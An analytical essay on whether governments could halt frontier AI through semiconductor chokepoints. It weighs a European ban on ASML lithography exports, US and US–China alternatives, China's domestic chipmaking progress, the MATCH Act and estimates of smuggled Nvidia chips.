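This proposal overstates how quickly a ban would work. The author expects the AI industry to "tread water", but stopping deliveries alone would take years to slow AI much. Europe could slow it faster by also withdrawing spare parts and maintenance, but that would cause a much more serious conflict with the countries that own the machines. AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders*, a digest entry on the piece, recommends it as an analysis of power but is sceptical of it as policy, because the ban would hurt European industry first.

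Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten made a milder proposal in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*. They would let ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely under democratic control. Their main target was Musk's planned Terafab. Van Gerven (2026) shares their concerns but replies in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI. Maheshwari and Barten's plan would fit existing practice better than a total ban, since the Dutch government prefers to decide licences case by case. But ASML already has more orders than it can fill, so any machine it refused to sell to Musk would probably go to one of his competitors.

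Casteels set out the main objections to the idea of European control in July 2026. ASML is a Dutch company, but less than 1% of its 2025 revenue came from Europe. It relies on a light source from San Diego and on precision parts from the United States, Japan and Taiwan. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports before, but always under American pressure.

Two Bruegel researchers, Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, argue that Europe has leverage if the United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep lithography machines from China. Casteels answers that the dependence is unequal, because the Netherlands would struggle to replace American customers and parts, while the US government can use the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) without Dutch consent.

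This is a strong argument about who would win a long dispute, but it doesn't show that a ban would fail in the meantime. The US couldn't use the FDPR to force ASML to deliver machines, because the rule can only block sales. If the US government withheld the light source in retaliation, ASML would build fewer machines, which is what supporters of the ban want.

### How the United States might retaliate

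The US government would do better to threaten to withhold something Europe needs every day. Dubach notes in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 70% of the EU's cloud computing. European companies also rely on American AI models, and in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its most advanced models. The restriction lasted nearly three weeks. Dada writes in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that no government had previously forced a company to withdraw a released frontier model.

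Europe would feel this kind of retaliation within days, while American AI companies might not feel the lack of new EUV machines for a year or more. A European government would therefore have to defend the ban to its voters while the retaliation was hurting them and before the ban had achieved much. The United States could also add tariffs or threaten to reduce its military protection of Europe.

Dada thinks any country that relies on a single source of leverage is in a weak position. She proposes a coalition of "AI middle powers" that could include the Netherlands for lithography, South Korea for memory and Japan for chipmaking equipment. She wants these countries to bargain together for access to frontier AI, not to halt its development. If they did support a halt, they could do far more than the Netherlands alone. South Korea's two memory makers produce roughly three-quarters of the world's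 HBM, and closing their production lines would cut the supply of AI chips within months.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, doubts that any single region controls enough of the AI supply chain to direct outcomes through chip allocation alone, according to Blackman's *ASML's warning for Europe*.

### What each approach could stop

A US-led halt would cover far more than a European ban. The United States could stop its own chip designers, use the FDPR to pressure TSMC and the memory makers, and regulate the data centres on its territory. Dubach puts the US share of measured computing power in AI clusters at 74.5%, China's at 14.1% and the EU's at 4.8%. China's share is uncertain, and Epoch AI's estimate of it, which counts chips by owner, is much lower.

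An agreement between the United States and China would extend the halt to Chinese fabs and data centres, which only the Chinese government could close without force. This is why MIRI's draft agreement gives these two countries the leading role.

| | European ban on ASML exports | US-led halt | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Stops nearly all sales | Could stop production by withholding American parts | Stops them, with Dutch help |
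| Chips from existing fabs outside China | Continue for years unless ASML also withdraws parts and service | Stop within months if Taiwan and South Korea comply | Stop within months on the same condition |
| Chips from Chinese fabs | Continue | Continue, though the fabs may lose foreign parts and service | Stop if China complies |
| Share of measured computing power covered | None | About 75% | About 89% |
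| Main political obstacle | American retaliation | Fear that China would take the lead | Distrust between the two governments |

Even a US–China agreement would depend on Taiwan, because neither government runs the fabs there. Taiwan would have to close its most important industry under a deal that it may not have negotiated and that China, which claims its territory, helped write. The United States could use the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) to force TSMC to comply, but a Taiwanese government that feared for its survival would have strong reasons to resist.

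### Why governments have not tried

Governments have so far used their control over chips to try to win the AI race. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the EU's foreign-policy research institute, EUISS, recounts that President Biden's national security adviser wanted "as large a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. By the time Biden left office, the United States had blocked shipments to China of AI chips, advanced memory, chipmaking equipment and design software, while leaving them all available to American companies.

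The Trump administration has the same aim. Its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and kept them out of the September 2026 talks with China, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has since suggested Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. Such a policy preserves a lead but does not limit the total number of chips.

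On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed, according to the list in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The arrangement gets several of the necessary governments used to coordinating their controls, but its purpose is to keep the supply chain running.

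The Netherlands has a lot to lose from a halt. ASML employs more than 44,000 people, according to tportal's *Šef najvrjednije europske IT kompanije oštro*, and had a market value of about €591 billion in September 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* reports that the company expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, with about 20% of its business in China.

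The Dutch government is already fighting to protect ASML's sales to China from the MATCH Act, an American bill that would force allies to tighten their export controls. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do." A ban on all exports would cost ASML roughly five times as much revenue as losing its sales to China.

The Dutch object partly to American coercion. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government prefers voluntary cooperation between countries, and the EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. A halt that everyone had negotiated would meet this objection, but it would not reduce the lost revenue, so other countries might have to share the cost.

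Taiwan's position is harder still, because electronics make up well over half of its exports and many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for TSMC's chips discourages China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to defend them. If the fabs closed, Taiwan could lose both income and some of its security. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Trump said at his November meeting with Xi that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Taiwan's leaders would be unlikely to give up any protection at such a time.

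A halt would strand much of the money now going into data centres in the United States. The comment piece proposing the European ban puts expected spending on data centres at $7 trillion worldwide by 2030, most of it in the United States. IO+ reports that the US government also earns money directly from some chip sales, because it let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

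Companies could also face penalties for helping to enforce a halt. In 2026, China adopted decrees that threaten heavy punishment for foreign firms that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If the United States alone led a halt, a supplier with business in both countries might have to break the law in one of them.

### Recent signs in both directions

Some influential people have become more open to slowing AI down, though none of them controls a government. Bill Gates wrote in 2026 that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, and Anthropic called for a "brake pedal" that summer. In a September essay, Amodei went further than he had been willing to go in January.

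Trump, by contrast, has asked American AI companies not to slow down. Before Xi's September visit, he wrote of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi has spoken more cautiously, saying that AI must always remain under human control, but he has also resisted calls to slow down.

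The September summit did create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House described the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". These arrangements commit neither country to limiting anything. Greer compared the channel to Cold War communications between the White House and the Kremlin, and said most governments do not have an AI department that others could call.

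Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. If true, this would be the first sign that the two leaders accept some common limits, but the report warrants caution because the White House had not yet published its account of the meeting. Global Times reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate more closely on AI safety risks.

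On the same day, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. It is hard to see how a government could hold this position and also sign an international ban on frontier training.

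Disputes between the two countries also limit what they could agree on. The United States restricted Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. In the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says both sides may prefer to build trust on easier subjects first, such as farm trade. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

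### Possible but not feasible

Critics can accept every claim about the chokepoints and still think the argument proves very little. The right governments could halt frontier AI because the supply chain is concentrated, but that is no reason to expect that they would, especially since they profit most from the industry. Similarly, the nuclear powers could have dismantled all their warheads at any time in recent decades, but they haven't.

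Advocates reply that a political barrier, unlike a physical one, can be removed if people change their minds. Krueger and Bourgon concede that political will is missing now. Nuclear history partly supports the advocates. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, largely because leaders who distrusted each other saw a common interest in reductions. But they never eliminated the warheads, and a halt that left some developers free to train larger models would be worth much less than a partial cut in warheads.

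Policy on AI and chips can also change quickly. The Netherlands reversed its decision on EUV sales to China within about a year, and the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models with a single order. But in both cases the United States was trying to protect its own advantage, whereas a halt would require it to give one up and trust that China was doing the same.

Advocates expect governments to take intermediate steps between an incident channel and a worldwide halt. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as the last stage of a longer process, whose earlier stages could give governments practice in sharing information and checking each other's claims. A serious accident might create the political will for a halt sooner, but it might also persuade each government that it needs the most powerful AI for its own defence.

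Because so few governments are involved, each has something close to a veto. If their leaders changed their minds only after China could make large numbers of advanced chips without foreign equipment, closing the Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean parts of the supply chain would no longer be enough to halt frontier AI.

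## China's own chip production

Chinese factories already make AI chips without EUV machines. The best-known are Huawei's Ascend chips, which SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, makes on DUV immersion machines from ASML. In late 2025, Huawei's output was 132,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, about 3% of the world total. At that rate, it would take about ten weeks to supply a training run that uses 100,000 H100-equivalents. This output is far too small to match that of the United States, but large enough to matter if a halt left China out.

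### How SMIC manages without EUV

Most of the immersion machines in China are NXT:1980i models. These can print lines 38 nanometres wide in one exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. SMIC's 7-nanometre process needs lines roughly half that width, so SMIC splits the pattern across two or more masks, a technique called multipatterning.

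In a simple version, the machine prints lines whose centres are 76 nanometres apart, and the fab trims them to 19 nanometres wide. The fab then coats the wafer again, and the machine prints a second set of lines halfway between the first. The finished layer has lines and gaps of 19 nanometres, which no single exposure on that machine could produce.

The second set has to be placed almost exactly right. The NXT:1980i can align layers to within about 2.5 nanometres, which is 13% of a 19-nanometre gap. Each extra pass also adds to the risk that dust or an etching fault will ruin a chip. If every extra pass ruined 2% of the chips on a wafer, 34 extra passes would halve the yield.

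Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%, according to a December 2026 analysis carried by Hindustan Times. If they are right, SMIC needs two wafers to get as many working chips as another fab gets from one. Each wafer also takes longer, because a layer with three exposures must go through the machine three times, with extra etching and cleaning in between. The 40% figure is unofficial, and yields vary with chip size because bigger chips are more likely to contain defects.

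Money can make up for much of this. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the method as much more expensive than TSMC's but still a way for Huawei to make near-frontier chips at scale despite sanctions. A government that sees AI chips as a national security matter may be willing to pay two or three times the normal price.

China is finding it harder to make more advanced chips. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometres. SMIC has been trying to make 5-nanometre chips with DUV machines, but apparently without a workable yield, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Huawei can still build faster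 systems by connecting more chips, but these will need more wafers and electricity.

### How large the gap is

In October 2026 Aqib Zakaria, a co-host of the podcast ChinaTalk, estimated that China had about one million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips, while the United States had more than thirty million, counting chips of all kinds. He warned that all such estimates are imprecise. Some of the Chinese-designed chips may have come from foreign factories, since TSMC made Huawei's chips until 2020. The estimate for China excludes imported Nvidia chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

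The gap looks smaller when every chip counts equally, however slow. Counting this way, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one instead of thirty to one. It also notes that the gap in computing power is larger than the gap in chip numbers.

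The ratio of Chinese to American chips matters most in a race between the two countries, but a halt depends more on how many chips a country has in total. A million H100-equivalents would support several frontier training runs, regardless of how many the United States had.

### Memory as a separate bottleneck

SMIC's processors are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the United States has blocked sales of advanced memory to China. Chinese companies therefore need to make their own, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is one of the country's main memory makers.

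Nicholas Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft told ChinaTalk that an NXT:1980i can print the memory chips for HBM2E, and perhaps for some HBM3. HBM2E is two generations behind the memory in Nvidia's B300 and moves data at less than half the speed. Huawei's chips can use HBM2E, but the slower memory leaves them idle more of the time.

Besides printing the memory chips, the manufacturer has to thin them, drill tiny vertical connections through them and stack them. One bad chip or joint can ruin a whole stack. If a stack had eight chips and each chip was added successfully 95% of the time, only 66% of the stacks would work. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have spent years reducing such losses.

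Memory also competes with processors for lithography machines. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House committee that China uses ASML's immersion machines to make all its HBM and every Huawei AI chip. CXMT can use the same machines to make ordinary memory, which has become very profitable as prices have risen sharply.

CXMT and another Chinese memory maker, YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A ban on new machines would therefore have little effect on their output at first. They could still fall short on HBM, because having the machines does not mean they can stack memory with few defects.

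China is better placed in advanced packaging. The Chinese firm SMEE has struggled to sell lithography machines for making chips, but it has found buyers for its packaging machines and spun off that business in 2025. Packaging requires much less precision than chipmaking, so foreign governments could not expect to stop Chinese packaging production for long.

### The machines China has bought

CTS, a new Washington think tank, published a detailed estimate of China's immersion lithography machines on 26 September 2026. Brown and Saif Khan, who wrote it, both used to work on technology policy for the US government and want a complete ban on further sales. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* reports their estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 were NXT:1980i models, 28 were more advanced and about 45 were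 older.

Brown and Khan's total excludes machines at foreign-owned fabs in China but includes any machines since retired or resold. Hindustan Times gives a similar estimate of at least 340 machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

Chinese fabs bought most of their NXT:1980i immersion machines after the Dutch government restricted better models in 2023. CTS estimates that they imported about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion in total. Tom's Hardware objects that nobody can reconstruct these numbers from ASML's accounts and that it is unclear how many machines are running. The numbers are still plausible, because they imply that Chinese fabs bought about 70% of the 129 immersion machines ASML sold worldwide in 2024 and 68% of the 131 it sold in 2025. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, also gives China's share in 2024 as 70%.

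Most of these sales were legal, because the Dutch government still approves some exports of the NXT:1980i to fabs that make older kinds of chips. But the same machine can also make advanced chips. A fab can upgrade its production line after the machine arrives, move the machine or its parts to a restricted fab, or split the work on the same wafers with other fabs. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) also found that Chinese companies not yet under restrictions could buy equipment that restricted ones could not. The Chinese state pays for much of this equipment. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of revenue from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled at every major toolmaker the committee examined.

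### Could China catch up within a decade?

To forecast China's output, Brown and Khan calculated how many AI chips its lithography machines could print if nothing else limited production. They assumed that China would learn to make the other equipment a fab needs, such as tools that etch wafers or deposit thin layers of material, because they expect lithography to be the last and hardest to replace. They also assumed that every suitable machine would be used only for AI chips.

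On these assumptions, the machines China already has could produce only about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States, and could not close the gap through 2035. If China kept importing machines at the 2024–25 rate, Brown told ChinaTalk, it could approach or even reach parity in ten years. This would also require American growth to slow and China to prioritize AI chips over its other needs.

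Imports alone would probably not close the gap with American production. Importing 90 machines a year for ten years would add 900 to the present 343, making the fleet about 3.6 times as large. If output rose in proportion, China would go from a tenth of American production to a little over a third. Closing the rest of the gap would require American production to grow more slowly than expected or Chinese fabs to get more from each machine.

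China's imports may also have peaked. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, then to 19% and 14% in the first two quarters of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML had said that 2024 sales were unusually high partly because it was delivering delayed orders. Parity within a decade is best read as Brown presents it, as something that could happen if several things went well for China.

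The figure of one-tenth understates how much Chinese production could undermine a halt. Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i in a well-equipped Chinese fab could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C chips a year. Even if a 910C did only half the work of an H100, 270 machines could then produce at least 13.5 million H100-equivalents a year, three-quarters of the world's rate in late 2025. The figure of one-tenth is presumably so low because Brown and Khan expect American output to grow enormously, which it would not do if a halt stopped American production.

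China could not reach 13.5 million soon, since it would have to stop using these machines to make memory and chips for cars and phones. But Huawei's output in late 2025, about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year, would need only about 11 machines on the same assumptions. Something other than the number of machines must be limiting production, most likely low yields, a shortage of HBM and a lack of other equipment that the United States restricts. If Chinese companies solve these problems, they could make many more chips without importing another lithography machine. AEI similarly estimates that China's existing DUV fleet could print millions of high-end chips.

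### Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion lithography machines. Reuters identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had taken over teams from leading Chinese lithography start-ups. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell about 10% in the two days after the news, according to a Reuters analysis.

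Investors may have overreacted. Twenty machines would be about 15% of the number ASML sold in 2025. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that the Chinese machines trail ASML's in performance and reliability and depend on critical foreign parts, mostly from Japan. Japan could therefore stop their production, at least for a while.

Even if a few machines work, they may not be reliable enough for a fab. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg that it is very hard to build machines this complex that run around the clock all year. William Beavington of the investment bank Jefferies added that earlier claims of Chinese breakthroughs in immersion lithography had proved wrong.

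Chinese fabs have had little reason to help domestic toolmakers improve their lithography machines. SMEE built a prototype for a 90-nanometre process in 2011 but has sold hardly any, because its customers could buy better machines from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chip manufacturer had dared to use such equipment in its fabs. A toolmaker needs customers who will run thousands of wafers and report what goes wrong, so the number of Aishengna machines in regular use will be a better measure of progress than the number built.

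### The Chinese EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had also built a prototype EUV machine. The government runs the project, apparently with extensive help from Huawei. Engineers built the machine partly from components of older ASML equipment, and about 100 recent graduates were disassembling parts to learn how to copy them. People on the project said it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

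The prototype can produce EUV light but had made no working chips by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The AI Futures Project compares the prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Gilli and colleagues argue that Chinese engineers could learn only part of what they need even from a complete ASML machine. They could measure its components and see how they fit together, but they would still lack experience in making thousands of parts work as one system. They would also lack the suppliers and maintenance teams to keep it running.

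### When China might match ASML

The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to forecast when Chinese machines will be good enough for large-scale production. Its researchers measure how long the world's industry took to go from early work on a technology to commercial production, then add that time to the date when China began. TSMC started 7-nanometre production with immersion machines in 2018, 30 years after the first DUV research tool. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE began in 2002, which would put China at the same stage in 2032. A later starting point, SMEE's first basic DUV machine in 2011, gives 2038.

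They also compare China's best current machine, a 2025 prototype, with its closest ASML equivalent, which dates from 2007. From that point, ASML took eight years to produce a machine capable of 7-nanometre work, and TSMC took 11 to start commercial production. At the same pace, China would have such a machine in 2033 and start commercial production in 2036. For EUV, the two methods together give dates between 2037 and 2044.

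| Forecast | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China 2025, a government plan of 2015 | Domestic production before 2025 | Domestic production before 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7-nanometre production in 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5-nanometre production in 2037–2044 |
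| Brown of CTS, October 2026 | Enough machines to expand AI chipmaking much only in the 2030s | No date given |

Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that China is 7 to 10 years from matching ASML, which fits these dates for immersion machines better than those for EUV. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. The estimates differ partly because they define success differently. Patel's date of 2030 for a pre-commercial EUV machine is compatible with the AI Futures dates, because ASML had pre-commercial machines for 13 years before it had commercial ones.

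China could move faster than ASML did, since it knows which methods worked and can hire people who used them. It has stolen trade secrets from ASML, and it can buy second-hand machines to study. The AI Futures researchers also think AI systems could speed up software and experiments, though they are unsure by how much. But China lacks suppliers as experienced as Zeiss and Trumpf, and Chinese firms provide less than 1% of the photoresists (light-sensitive chemicals) that the country's fabs need for DUV.

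The July news came a month after this forecast but barely changes it. The researchers already knew of a Chinese plan to mass-produce immersion machines in 2027, and they expected it to take several more years before fabs could use those machines for large-scale 7-nanometre production. But their dates are rough, because they rest almost entirely on one company's history. The mid-2030s for immersion machines and around 2040 for EUV seem reasonable central estimates, though there is a real chance that China will be several years early.

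### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would forbid sales of immersion machines to anyone in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, so a fab could no longer qualify to buy one by promising to make older chips. The bill would also limit servicing and spare parts for five named companies, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, and all their subsidiaries.

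The US government would first ask the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equivalent rules. If they refused, it would extend American controls to their machines through the foreign direct product rule. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, the deadline is 150 days in the Senate text, with a single extension of up to 90 days, and 240 days in the House text.

The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence bill or voted on it, but Congress has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on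 14–15 December.

FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, suggests in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that the servicing ban could make Huawei's DUV fleet obsolete within a few years. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese fabs would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. Both claims are uncertain because no one has tried such a ban on a fleet of more than 300 machines whose owners have had years to prepare.

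Amuse on X objects that the president can already tighten controls and press allies, and that a law would weaken his negotiating position by showing the Dutch in advance what he may accept. Someone organising a halt might see that inflexibility as an advantage, because a law would be harder to trade away for a commercial concession. But the president might need to offer China something in return for an agreement, and access to older machines is one of the few things it wants badly.

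### Whether controls speed up China's independence

The most common objection to the MATCH Act is that it would push China to build its own industry sooner. Bernstein, cited in Hindustan Times, estimates that local firms received more than a quarter of China's spending on chipmaking tools in 2026, up from less than a tenth five years earlier. Triolo thinks China's immersion machines would get a huge boost if the act forced ASML to withdraw its engineers. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that Aishengna could then hire ASML's local staff, take over its machines and study their data.

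ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, supports restricting sales of the most advanced machines to China but wants to keep selling older ones. In Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA stoppt Server-Lieferungen, ASML warnt vor zu strikten Beschränkungen*, he argues that controlled sales let Western companies monitor and partly influence what Chinese fabs do. He also has a financial interest in these sales, since ASML would lose about a fifth of its revenue if it lost China.

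Defenders of the controls answer that China was seeking independence in chipmaking long before the controls began. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites the Made in China 2025 targets, which called for Chinese immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The plan dates from 2015, four years before the Netherlands blocked the first EUV sale. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would in any case use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market.

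This shows that the Chinese government already wanted independence, but not that Chinese chipmakers did. SMIC and its rivals avoided local machines as long as they could buy from ASML, which deprived Chinese toolmakers of the customers they needed to improve. Export controls changed that for etching and deposition tools, whose Chinese makers have since had strong sales. The controls also changed state spending. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, China's third national chip fund prioritized chipmaking equipment after the United States tightened its controls.

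A ban would therefore probably lead China to develop its own chipmaking machines sooner, as the objection says. But even if it made China independent a few years earlier, it would very likely reduce the country's chipmaking capacity into the early 2030s. Without a ban, China would gain 450 machines over the next five years if it imported 90 a year. To replace them, Aishengna would have to increase production from five machines in 2026 to an average of 90 a year almost immediately, and its machines would have to work as well as ASML's.

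Servicing is a closer call, because Chinese fabs would lose output within a year or two but their engineers would gain useful repair skills.

Critics make a similar argument about finished chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that shutting his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* treats this as the strongest argument against the restrictions. More customers will help Huawei pay for better designs and attract programmers to its software. But they can do little to raise SMIC's yield or create HBM, so chip output will probably respond slowly.

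The best export policy for enabling a halt depends on when governments might agree to one. If they agreed within the next five years, a ban on selling chipmaking machines to China would leave fewer Chinese chips and fabs to deal with. If they waited until the late 2030s, China might already have its own machines, and a policy that had kept it dependent on ASML for longer would have been more useful.

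### Chinese fabs in a halt

A halt imposed without China would leave SMIC's fabs running. Other governments could withhold machines, parts and repairs, but this would take time to have an effect. If yields held up for 12 to 18 months before falling, and Huawei kept shipping at its late-2025 rate, it would add about 530,000 to 790,000 H100-equivalents in that time to the million or so already in China. The additions alone would be enough for five to seven training runs of 100,000 chips each.

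Japan could probably act faster than the Netherlands by withholding photoresist, because Chinese firms supply so little of it. Chinese fabs would use their stockpiles and look for smuggled supplies, but they could not print chip layers without photoresist. China would regard the cutoff as a serious attack on its economy, since these fabs also make chips for its cars and appliances. It might retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and other materials, and it would have even less reason to accept a halt to frontier AI.

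Under an agreement, the Chinese government would close the AI production lines itself, and other countries would only have to check that it had done so. They would have few places to inspect, because the 7-nanometre process needs a large, clean factory with hundreds of specialised tools. Inspectors could start from ASML's records of where it delivered its immersion machines and ask to see each one. They could count new Chinese-made machines at the factory where they are built, since one company makes them and expects to build only about 20 in 2027.

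Inspectors would have more trouble checking what the lithography machines were printing. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and nobody would agree to close all the fabs that make them. A fab could claim to be making these chips while doing some of the work on AI processors, then send the unfinished wafers elsewhere. Inspectors could look for the extra masks and exposures that multipatterning needs, and monitor the lines that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and join it to processors.

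These checks would become harder as China built more of its own machines. In 2026 nearly every immersion machine in a Chinese fab came from ASML, so inspectors could use a foreign company's records to find out whether one was missing. By the late 2030s, they might have to rely on Chinese toolmakers' records and on visits to the factories.

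## Smuggling and rented computing power

Chinese companies train many of their best models on Nvidia chips, even though the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers bring some of the chips into China. Others stay in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies rent time on them over the internet. The US government also permits some sales. These were at first limited to weakened chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but since January 2026 they may include the more powerful H200.

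If governments cannot keep chips away from one country's companies, they may struggle to enforce a worldwide halt. But the US government hardly tried to stop the rentals until November 2026, and the results since then are more encouraging for advocates of a halt than the earlier years of leakage.

### Smuggled chips

The most careful public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

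Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went missing or were sent to China. It then lowered the total for allegations that might be false and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

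The second calculation started with the resale market in China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters had found 70 to 100 dealers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a dealer, and got about 700,000 chips.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both draw on an earlier CNAS study of smuggling in 2024. They can also change substantially with new evidence. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced a single large case.

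SemiAnalysis thinks the true number is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each, the average for OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. Some of them presumably arrived in 2026.

Part of their evidence is public. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap could be harmless, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. But servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. In the two largest cases that Epoch AI lists, an H100-equivalent cost roughly $15,000 to $18,000. At those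 prices, $11 billion would buy 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI estimates for the previous two years combined. However, the customs category includes ordinary servers, and SemiAnalysis gives no error range and keeps some of its data private.

Other investigators agree that the smuggling continues. C4ADS, a non-profit that studies illicit trade, compared Chinese government records with trade and company data. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) concludes from this comparison that restricted chips are likely still reaching China, including its universities.

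### The main investigations

Two cases account for most of the alleged total. In the first, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed it on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the hardware to China, but suggests that at least half of the $2.5 billion arrived there.

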